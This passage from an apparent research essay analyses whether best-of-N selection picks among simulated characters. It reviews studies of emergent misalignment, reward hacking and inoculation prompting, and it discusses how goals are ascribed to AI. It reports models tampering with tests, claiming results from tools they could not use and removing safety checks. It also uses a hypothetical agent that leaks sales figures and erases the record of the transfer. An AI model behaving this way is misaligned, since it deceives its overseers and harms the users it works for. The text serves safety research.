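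Selection can also act only within each character's samples. If longer patches pass more often, and to the same extent for both characters, selection will favour longer patches from each character. A change in an unscored trait such as length is therefore not enough to show that the scorer is choosing among characters. We would also have to check whether the trait correlates with the score among samples from the same character.

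### How the answer depends on who counts as a character

These calculations work for a continuous range of personas as well as for a short list of distinct people. Choi and Li write their mixture as an integral over such a range, and the chain rule still applies. For example, we could let honesty run from 0 to 1 and calculate how far selection moves its distribution.

Deciding what counts as the same character is harder. Suppose the careful coder has good days, which make up one attempt in five and on which its patch always passes, and bad days, on which it never does. The coder still passes 20% of the time, so every figure about the patches stays the same. But if we count the good-day coder and the bad-day coder as two characters, the part of the selection that falls on the character rises from 0.10 to 1.43 nats, out of the same total of 1.47. If we instead treat the coder and the test-gamer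 as moods of a single Assistant, that part drops to zero.

Dividing characters more finely can only raise the share of the choice that falls on the character or leave it unchanged. At the extreme, if we defined a separate character for every possible text, the whole choice would fall on characters by definition. The biologist on the best day of their life is a problem here for the same reason they were a problem for the character view.

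We need a reason outside the formula for where we draw the line between the character and the plan. A reasonable test is whether a difference carries over to the author's later work. If a coding agent writes a good patch on a good day, the good day may be over by the next bug, so we should count it as part of the plan. A willingness to cheat on tests belongs with the character, because it would probably show up again. We can measure this by continuing the selected samples and seeing which of their features persist.

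The test-gamer's share depends less on these decisions. If we divide the careful coder into two characters, or into twenty, the test-gamer still accounts for 17.4% of the passing patches, as long as we can tell which patches are the test-gamer's.

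## Whether choosing for a score changes traits that were not scored

The calculations do not show how strongly traits are correlated in a real model's samples. Researchers have studied this mostly by training a model on one kind of bad output and seeing what else changes, rather than by selecting among samples.

### What each view predicts

If choosing by score selects characters, unscored traits should change together, like one person's habits, whereas if it selects plans, they should change only as far as the task requires. Suppose we select code patches for speed. Faster code often uses more memory, so an increase in memory use would be consistent with both views. But fast code doesn't require a rude message to the user. If the fastest patches came with ruder messages, the character view could explain it (perhaps many experts in fast code are brusque), but the plan view couldn't.

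This test can mislead if the scorer rewards a trait that nobody meant it to reward, as when a reward model scores long answers too highly. It can also mislead if traits go together only as a matter of style. For example, a model that writes terse code may then write a terse message, whatever its personality. The most informative pairs are therefore traits that concern unrelated subjects but are likely to occur in the same kind of character, such as writing insecure code and showing contempt for people.

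### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues tested almost exactly that pair in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole, and then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

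This spread to unrelated behaviour is the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier. Writing insecure code doesn't require a model to want power over people, so the plan view has trouble explaining the spread. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment was largely absent, so the code alone doesn't explain it either.

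Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write the training reply. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes them for a security course is probably a teacher. They also mention a case that doesn't involve malice, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a writer from the late 19th century would use those names and give that number.

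The origin of the bad code may matter too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions that people had written for real projects. As long as the model stayed coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Honest programmers leave security holes by accident, so their code is weaker evidence of malice, although the two data sets also differ in other ways.

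Even on the eight selected questions, about four in five samples from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were not misaligned. If every question had the 6% rate, 16 samples would include at least one misaligned answer about 63% of the time, so a scorer would often have both kinds to choose from. The true percentage is probably lower, because a few questions may account for most of the misaligned answers.

### Rewarding a model for bad answers

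Betley and colleagues supplied the insecure code to their model, whereas best-of-N picks from what the model writes. Reinforcement learning is closer to best-of-N because it makes the model's own high-scoring samples more probable. Wang and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and to a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained without safety data. They used one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones, in code, health, law and car maintenance.

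The models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned on unrelated questions in many of these areas, and the helpful-only version became more misaligned. Because a reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Reasoning models produce reasoning text before answering, so the researchers could also look for characters there. The original o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded insecure code, the helpful-only version's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona instead. Reasoning from other models mentioned "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a character that users invented to get around a chatbot's restrictions. These remarks fit the character view well, but they may not have caused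 the models' answers.

Wang and colleagues found evidence about causes in the network's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text.

1. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became, on average, after training on bad answers.
2. They artificially increased each of the top 1,000 in the original GPT-4o to see which ones produced misaligned answers.
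3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked whether reducing them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any bad training, the researchers identified a few directions in the model's activity. Removing activity along these directions throughout the bad training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding such activity to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

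This is strong evidence that the unscored traits are tied together inside the model, and were before the bad training. But there seems to be more than one bundle of traits. Several of the other nine features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm. Increasing the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while increasing a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also gave models different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature, so if there is a character behind the behaviour, it is probably a blend.

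### Cheating on tests, with and without permission

Wang and colleagues also studied models that resemble the test-gamer in that they reward hack, which means they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. One model in the o3-mini family learned to tamper with the tests on programming problems because its grader didn't detect the tampering, and by the end of training it did so about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same problems with a stricter grader almost never did. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on tests.

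None of these models gave a misaligned answer on the main set of questions. But both cheating models were more likely than their honest counterparts to claim results from tools they couldn't use, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective. So test-gaming did come with other traits, but they were closer to cutting corners and hiding it than to seeking power. An engineer who checked selected patches only for open malice would miss these traits.

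Other studies have found a broader effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) lists reward hacking in production reinforcement learning as a known cause of emergent misalignment, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose clearly at about the point in training when models began to hack, and didn't rise in models that never learned to hack.

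*Shallow Beliefs* also reports on models trained with a prompt that presented hacking as aligned behaviour. They learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in models trained to write insecure code, which did not become broadly misaligned when each training prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The technique is called inoculation prompting.

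The effect of permission is the best training evidence for the character view, because the rewarded behaviour stays the same and only its implications about the writer change. The same reasoning applies to selection. Suppose that 5% of the simulated programmers are dishonest and game the tests 60% of the time, while the honest ones do so 2% of the time. A gamed patch then has a 61% chance of coming from a dishonest programmer. If the prompt permits gaming and the honest programmers start doing it 40% of the time, that chance drops to 7%. The gamed patch we choose still wouldn't fix the bug, but we would have much less reason to think its author is dishonest.

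Permission may hide some misalignment rather than prevent it, though. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on general tests but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the training context. And *Shallow Beliefs* found that first using synthetic documents to teach a model that hacking is compatible with good behaviour didn't have the same protective effect. The model expressed that belief when asked and defended it in debate. A model's stated view of what a hack means evidently doesn't always determine how the hack affects its other behaviour.

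### When the characters themselves blur

The explanation so far is that bad training gives a bad character a larger share of the output. Costa and Vicente propose that such training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. In the mixture notation, this collapse changes p(y | c), the distribution of what each character writes, rather than the shares p(c).

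The experiment used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each character, it rated 30 items from a morality questionnaire ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Fine-tuning on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente compared the ten ratings each character gave each item. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, in 2 after secure code, and in none before fine-tuning. A general loss of ability doesn't explain this, because none of the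 four models became detectably less accurate on a broad test of knowledge.

A simple switch to an evil character doesn't fit the ratings well either. When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. But most of the insecure-code models, when answering without a role, had high ratings in every category, including care and fairness. Costa and Vicente also cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that the distance between a prompt and the training data predicted harmful answers after fine-tuning. Prompting a model to play an evil character gave a different pattern.

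Some of the evidence for collapse is less specific to harmful training. A measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente examined the internal representations of only one model, Qwen3. Its representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after insecure code than after secure code, but the difference was small except in the last layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning also lowered Qwen3's coherence score from 99 out of 100 to about 50, so this comparison is between two rather impaired models.

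Costa and Vicente say that both changes can happen together. The distinction matters for best-of-N because selection can't cause collapse: it doesn't change the model's parameters, so each character stays as distinct as it was. If collapse accounts for part of emergent misalignment, selection alone would change unscored traits less than training did.

### What carries over from training to selection

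The effects of training and selection on other traits both depend on which traits go together. If a patch that games its tests is evidence of a dishonest author when a model is trained on it, it may also be evidence of one when the same model writes it. The training results apply to selection only if the model's samples for a single prompt differ in character. Neither the training experiments nor the study of the Assistant axis shows that they do.

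The size of the change doesn't carry over from fine-tuning to selection, because fine-tuning can turn a very weak link between two traits into a large effect and one round of selection can't. Suppose each insecure training example favours a malicious author by a factor of only 1.01. If the model combined 6,000 such examples like an ideal reasoner, which fine-tuning only roughly resembles, the log-odds of a malicious author would rise by about 60 nats. Best-of-16 can raise a character's share by at most a factor of 16, or about 2.8 nats.

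Training also changes behaviour outside the training task. A model trained on insecure code answers questions about money or politics differently in every later conversation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. By contrast, if we use best-of-16 to choose a gamed patch, the next user who asks for financial advice gets the same model as before. The choice can affect later behaviour only if the chosen text stays in the prompt, as when a coding agent continues from its own patch, or if developers train on it.

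### Best-of-N with agreement measured

The closest thing to a direct test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) took factual questions and added a hint from the user that a wrong answer was right. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

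Researchers divided questions into those where the reward favoured agreeing with the user and those where it favoured correcting the user, then ran best-of-N on both groups with a different model. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second. The result they proved for best-of-N is the same covariance result that applies to any unscored trait.

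The experiment confirms that best-of-N can change a trait that the scorer wasn't asked to rate, and that we can predict the direction of the change. It doesn't show whether the scorer chose among characters, because the reward model could have rewarded the agreement in each answer directly. A scorer that gives higher scores to plans containing the words "you're right" would produce the same result. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether the chosen answers also changed in ways that didn't affect the reward model's scores, such as flattering the user about something else.

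Selection can do very little when nearly all of a model's samples share the same trait. If a fraction p of the samples agree with the user, selection changes that fraction by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), for a given difference in how highly the scorer ranks agreeing and disagreeing answers. This product is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time, and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. A biased scorer can therefore increase agreement very little if the model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

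### Training on selected answers

Developers often use best-of-N to produce training data, and training on the selected answers changes the model. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied several such methods on 108 models they had deliberately given a fault, such as reward hacking, emergent misalignment or sycophancy. One method drew three answers, kept the one the model assigned the highest average probability per token, and fine-tuned the model on it. Another used a small reranking model to choose the answer.

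Across methods of this general kind, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, while sycophancy fell in 25% and rose in most of the others. Africa and Mani included two checks that count against interpreting this as selection favouring some characters over others.

One experiment varied the number of candidate answers for a model that hacked its rewards. Drawing a single answer, which involves no choice, reduced the hacking about as much as choosing among several, or more. Another experiment compared the answers' scores with their faults and found little connection. In one large model, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across ten bands of score. If high-scoring answers are about as bad as low-scoring ones, choosing by score can't change much. Most of the improvement probably came from training the model on its own answers, whichever ones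 were chosen.

Sycophancy may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 percentage points after training on single, unselected answers, but rose by 4.2 points after training on the most probable of three. Africa and Mani conclude that the selection caused the increase, although the significant difference they report in the direct comparison is for another method. Even if they are right, the increase could have happened without selecting for a sycophantic character. Sycophantic answers in these models followed a rigid template of approval and praise, which may have made them more probable and so more likely to be selected.

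Compliance with harmful requests also rose after this training, although the samples weren't scored for it. Before the training, the models almost never complied with a standard set of such requests, scoring 0.003 on average. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. But even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so we can't attribute the increase to selection without a comparison that leaves selection out.

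Training on selected outputs could in principle cause emergent misalignment if enough of them are bad. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In the earlier example of the careful coder and the test-gamer, 17.4% of the passing patches were gamed. That is below both levels, but they are not safe limits, because the toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

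### Continuing from a chosen patch

No known published experiment selects samples on one score, measures traits tied to that score only through character, and then lets the model continue without further selection. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

1. Give a model several hundred bugs with visible tests that a patch can game, and draw 64 patches for each bug from the same prompt. Hidden tests reveal which patches game the visible ones.
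2. Have a judge who doesn't know the test results rate every patch for unscored traits. Some should be traits that the character view links to gaming, such as false claims in the message to the user. Others should be unrelated, such as indenting with tabs instead of spaces.
3. For each bug, pick one patch that passes the visible tests and another at random.
4. Leave the picked patch in the conversation, set a new task that has no tests, and draw one reply. Count the false claims in that reply.
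5. Repeat step 4 with the same patches but a different history. In one version the original prompt permits gaming, and in another a colleague wrote the patch.

The judge in step 2 must be independent of the scorer, because a scorer's own ratings exaggerate the effect of selection, as Kumar and colleagues' test with 64 candidates showed. Step 4 uses a single draw because a scorer that kept choosing could reproduce the trait by itself.

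Let h(y) be the probability that the reply after patch y contains a false claim. Selection changes how often each patch y turns up, but it doesn't change h(y). Suppose h is 30% after a gamed patch and 2% after any other. If selection raises the share of gamed patches from 5% to 17.4%, the share of next replies that contain a false claim rises from 3.4% to 6.9%, even though those replies are never scored. An experiment would need about 630 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

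If the scorer chooses only among plans, false claims in the new task should be about as common after a chosen patch as after a random one. The single-character view predicts the same for a post-trained model, so running the experiment on its base model as well would help, because that pool should contain more kinds of author. If the scorer chooses among characters, false claims should be more common after gamed patches, and permission to game should shrink the difference even though the patches are identical.

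The version in which a colleague wrote the gamed patch tests a simpler explanation, that the model continues dishonestly just because its context contains dishonest text. If the model made as many false claims after a colleague's gamed patch as after its own, that would be evidence of imitation rather than of an author who persists from one task to the next.

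## Whether simulated characters have goals

If a coding agent kept making false claims after a gamed patch, we would know that it had a habit, but not whether it wanted anything. People can exaggerate out of habit, without any purpose. On the character view, the simulated characters that write the samples have aims as well as different habits. Having aims could mean several things.

### Stated, served and standing goals

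Suppose a model writes a patch that speeds up an online shop's checkout and also sends the shop's sales figures to an outside address.

1. The patch has a stated goal if it mentions one, as in the comment "Goal: faster checkout".
2. The patch has a served goal if its parts work together to bring about a result. One function collects the sales figures, another sends them at night, and a third deletes the record of the transfer. Together they serve the goal of getting the figures out unnoticed, which no comment mentions.
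3. The author has a standing goal if it would go on pursuing the result in later steps and in changed circumstances. If the shop blocked the outside address, an author with this standing goal would look for another way to send the figures.

A code comment can state a goal that the code doesn't serve. A cake recipe serves the goal of producing a cake, but it does nothing to find eggs when the shop has run out. A standing goal is a disposition to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's dispositions to act separately from its internal representations.

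The plan view requires only served goals, because what a finished patch does depends on its code. The claim that unscored traits go together requires no goals, since misleading comments could accompany gamed tests out of habit. But the scorer chooses among agents with goals of their own only if the characters writing the samples have standing goals that differ from sample to sample. On the single-character view, all the samples share the Assistant's standing goals.

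We can learn almost nothing about standing goals from a one-line answer. If we ask for 17 × 24, a pedant, a flatterer and a spy would all write 408. The model may not be simulating any one of them in particular, just as it had no particular object fixed in the game of 20 questions. A one-line answer also has no later steps in which a standing goal could matter.

When an agent works for hours with tools, some commands fail and some files turn out to be missing. Each setback shows whether the agent gives up or tries another way to get the same result. The agent's earlier steps also narrow down which character the model could be simulating, and any lasting goals that character has will affect later steps.

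### Ascribing goals that predict behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can make sense of its behaviour as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view doesn't require a belief to match any particular state inside the system. We could therefore establish from a coding agent's behaviour that it wants people to accept its patches, even if we couldn't find that wish anywhere in the network.

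Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of this view in their work on what ChatGPT wants. In a comment on a newsletter by pauldfr, Goldstein says that desires exist if the best theory of psychology needs them to explain behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology needs them to explain its data. He treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own desires, and thinks it is misguided to look for one set of desires that belongs to the whole model.

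*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies Dennett's version to simulated characters. It contrasts a chatbot with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the castaway's brother joined him and each separately predicted what Wilson would do, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong. But two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can both check its reply.

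A game of Dungeons and Dragons is a harder case. Roberta plays a ruthless queen who desires order at court. Keeling and Street conclude that there are good grounds to deny that the queen has a mind of her own. The queen's desire helps the other player predict what Roberta will do, but the player could predict it equally well from Roberta's own desire to keep the game going and her idea of the queen. Roberta's desire and her idea of the queen also account for the moments when the players stop to argue about the rules.

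They think a chatbot's character is different because it has no player behind it. Several copies of a model may produce one conversation, and a post-trained network often behaves like a base model when it isn't writing dialogue. The coin-flip test makes this less certain. The model favoured the Assistant's preferred task even while writing the user's words, which looks as if one player's preferences were affecting both roles.

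Keeling and Street also accept that some characters are too simple to have minds. If a user types "You are a pirate", we can predict the pirate talk from that instruction alone, without ascribing beliefs and desires to the pirate. The programmer implied by a ten-line patch may be no more complex than the pirate. By this standard, none of the simulated authors of 16 short patches may have goals worth ascribing, but an agent that has worked for hours could well have them.

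In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" or "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief or desire, whether or not it has a real one. He attributes these to conversation threads rather than to the network or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account is mostly about mechanics and avoids the interesting problems of what we are interacting with.

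In best-of-N sampling with sixteen samples, the scorer chooses among sixteen continuations of one thread. If each continuation counts as its own agent, the scorer always chooses among agents, even when all sixteen have the same goal. It chooses among goals only if different continuations would go on to pursue different results.

### Role play and empty explanations

Shanahan and colleagues find it useful to describe characters in terms of beliefs and desires, but warn against taking this literally. They describe a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down". When a chatbot claims that it would protect itself, it is playing a character who would make that claim, and its training data contain many such characters. On this account, the patch that leaks sales figures matches what a thief would write without there being an actual thief.

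Other philosophers have related doubts. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, analyses our interactions with chatbots as make-believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the meaning of the outputs but accepts that chatbots may lack ordinary communicative intentions. One reason is that the reward models used in training track the combined preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the person in the conversation.

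Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when the system can affect the world, for example by sending email. Learning that a deceptive agent was only playing a role is little help to someone who has sent it real money, or to the shop whose sales figures leaked. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models and say that further training may blur the line between simulator and character. Their caution is a reason not to say that the simulated author really wanted the figures, but we can still predict that it will try again.

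Another objection to Janus's vocabulary of simulators and characters is that it explains little about how models work. If we say that a model hard-coded the expected test values because it was simulating a cheater, but our only evidence for that character is the hard-coded values, we have explained nothing. If the same model then fixes the next bug honestly, we can say that a different character wrote that patch, so no result could count against the explanation.

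Pauldfr has a similar doubt about experiments that activate a direction in a network and get matching behaviour. If we activate a direction that means "evil" and the model behaves badly, we may not have learned much about why it behaves badly in other cases. Describing a model as a character explains something only when the description predicts behaviour that we didn't use to identify the character. Interpretationists can accept this, because they think attributing a goal is justified only if it helps predict behaviour.

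### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Even if we could predict everything an agent does, we wouldn't know what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a simple kind of agent, described by a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

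Suppose an agent hard-codes the expected values when it can see the tests and repairs the bug when it can't. Let R be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for the alternative. Then three very different agents behave the same way.

| Planner | Reward with visible tests | Reward with hidden tests | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | Hard-code 1, repair 0 | Hard-code 0, repair 1 | Hard-codes if visible, repairs if hidden |
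| Picks the action with the lowest reward | Hard-code −1, repair 0 | Hard-code 0, repair −1 | Hard-codes if visible, repairs if hidden |
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for both | 0 for both | Hard-codes if visible, repairs if hidden |

The first agent is rational and always gets what it wants. The second has the reward −R and plans so badly that it always gets the opposite of what it wants. The third wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can pair the function with a planner that ignores rewards and follows that policy.

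The same problem affects more sensible interpretations. Perhaps the agent plans well and wants to pass the tests with as little work as possible. Or perhaps it wants to repair bugs but mistakes any tests it can see for a full description of the job. With better planning, the first agent would cheat more skilfully, while the second would stop hard-coding.

We might hope to choose the simplest interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue as follows.

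1. If we apply the planner to the reward, we get the policy. So a pair that fits the behaviour can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Once we have the policy, each pair in the table takes only a few more instructions. For the first pair, these are "give 1 to whatever the policy does, then pick the highest".
3. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. If we take any other pair that fits and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, we get another pair that fits and is almost equally simple.

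So we can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants something or wants the opposite. The argument depends on using a programming language in which steps like these are short. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter name for the sensible pair, but that would build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than pairs like those in the table. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include details like this and specify how far each one counts as a mistake.

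This is a problem for interpretationists who rely on efficient description. Keeling and Street count a pattern as real if it describes behaviour more efficiently than the full physical details do. The agent's goal may pass this test, but so may the policy alone, or the opposite goal combined with a planner that always fails.

Interpretationists can reply that they look for an interpretation that makes the system rational, which excludes the planner that always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions such as rationality normative, because observation can't supply them. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want. The assumptions are probably safer for simulated characters than for an arbitrary machine, because the model learned from text by people who mostly tried to get what they wanted. They are less safe for a blend of many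 authors or a character based on a fictional AI.

### One chosen patch

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the agent's whole policy, but someone who installs a patch sees only one action in one situation. If the patch hard-codes the expected values, its author may have wanted to pass the tests, or may have thought only the listed inputs mattered. The model may also have been continuing a file that already contained hard-coded values, without any goal.

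Choosing by score makes it even harder to infer a goal. Suppose a patch involves two design decisions with four options each, and only one of the 16 combinations gets a top score. An author aiming at the score always finds that combination, while an author with no aim picks at random and finds it one time in 16. If we draw a single patch and it has that combination, the odds that its author was aiming at the score rise by a factor of 16.

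Now suppose we draw 16 patches from the same author and keep the best. Even with an aimless author, the pool contains the right combination about 64% of the time (1 − (15/16)¹⁶), so finding it now raises the odds that the author was aiming at the score by a factor of only about 1.6. The chosen patch serves the goal of a high score as well as before, but sampling and scoring can explain this even if the author didn't aim at it.

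### What could narrow the choice

We can learn more about a simulated character by seeing how it behaves in different circumstances. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a false answer many times. The answers should vary widely if the agent is making things up, but hardly at all if it is playing someone who sincerely believes the falsehood. A deceptive character may also give consistent answers within one conversation, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows.

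Their example is a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and one who knows its age but not its mileage. We would expect the dealer to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. We could run a similar test on a gamed patch by telling the agent that some users can read code and others can't. An author who misunderstood the task would describe the patch to both groups in much the same way, while one who is hiding something would admit to hard-coding only when the user would notice it anyway.

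However, a new prompt can also produce a new simulated author. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changes in context easily change a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. To reduce this problem, we can copy the conversation up to and including the chosen patch and give each copy a different next message, which we can't do with a person. But even a complete set of results would give us only a policy, and every policy is also consistent with the opposite goal, pursued by a planner that always fails.

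Looking inside the network might help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour alone. The Decoder describes Chalmers's programme of "propositional interpretability", which would identify attitudes such as "I want to win" from a system's internals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* holds that, to count as beliefs, internal representations should usually be true, cohere with one another, occur across different topics and guide what the system does. Goals can't be true or false, but we could expect them to meet the last two conditions.

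The "toxic persona" feature guides behaviour, but it is closer to a personality trait than to a particular result an author wants. To find a goal, we would look for a representation of a result, such as the tests passing, and replace it with one of a different result. If the agent then changed its steps to reach the new result, we would have good evidence of a goal.

The network may not store goals in such a lasting form. Keeling and Street cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal representations of emotions. These reflect the emotion relevant at a given point in the text and don't by themselves track any one speaker's feelings. If goals work the same way, the model may have to infer a character's goal again from the conversation at each step.

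A simpler intervention is to give the agent more time to reason and see whether it stops hard-coding or cheats more skilfully. This works only if the extra reasoning doesn't also change the goal.

Standing goals should show most clearly after the scorer stops choosing, so the experiment that continues from a chosen patch could also test for them. In the online shop, we could install the chosen patch, block the outside address, and see whether the agent tries to send the figures another way more often than after a randomly picked patch.

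Keeling and Street argue that a character exists in the conversation rather than in one copy of a network, and that a sufficiently similar model could continue it. We could test this by giving the shop conversation to a different model. If that model also looked for another way to send the figures, the text might be enough to preserve the goal. If only the original model did, the goal would depend on something in that network.

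An agent that stopped trying would be harder to interpret. It may never have had a standing goal, or a different character may have replaced the one that did. Keeling and Street allow for such replacements when a user's prompt causes a sudden and radical change in a character's behaviour. To make a replacement less likely, we could report the blocked address in an ordinary error message and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

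## What this does to the argument that any goal can be joined to any planner

One argument for the orthogonality thesis relies on an agent made from a planner with no aims of its own and an objective that we can swap. Best-of-N sampling is a working example of such an agent only to the extent that its aims come from the scorer rather than the language model. If a chosen patch keeps trying to send a shop's sales figures to an outside address, the system that chose it has acquired an aim that did not come from its scorer.

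### A planner and a replaceable end

The planner-plus-objective argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A planner finds effective means to whatever end we give it.
2. The end is an input, and we can replace it without changing the planner.
3. So an agent with that planner's ability and any end at all can exist.

The first premise depends largely on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He holds that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to have all his operations on Tuesdays.

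*General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong, 2013) gives more support to the second premise. Some AI designs maximise a utility function, a formula that rates outcomes. If the builders wrote that formula into the program, they could write in a different one, and the thesis would be trivially true of such designs. Armstrong grants that neural networks, evolved programs and people have no separate formula to replace, so he looks for ways to attach a goal from outside.

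One version of the argument uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen. We connect it to a second AI of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. The second AI asks the oracle what each action it is considering would lead to, then takes the one that best achieves G. Together they pursue G with the oracle's predictive ability, whatever G is.

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong mentions best-of-N, but it has nearly the same design as an oracle paired with an AI that has goal G, with the language model as the oracle and the scorer as the AI. Best-of-N also makes the second premise concrete. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour fits many splits between planner and goal, but engineers can still find the scorer because it is a separate program that they can take out and replace.

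The designs differ in which component supplies the options. Armstrong's second AI can ask the oracle about any action, and the oracle only reports the consequences. In best-of-N, the language model writes the options and the scorer can only choose among them. Even if the model describes each option honestly, the scorer never sees the ones it left out.

### The price of a rare plan

Suppose a saboteur wants a patch with a hidden security hole, and the model writes one once in a million tries. The chance of getting at least one such patch is 0.0016% with 16 samples, about 63% with a million (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000), and about 95% with three million.

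By contrast, a maintainer might want a readable patch, which the same model writes one time in ten. Sixteen samples have an 81% chance of including at least one, while the saboteur would need about 1.7 million samples for the same chance of success. If ability means how well a system achieves its goal, then swapping the maintainer's scorer for the saboteur's changes both the system's goal and its ability.

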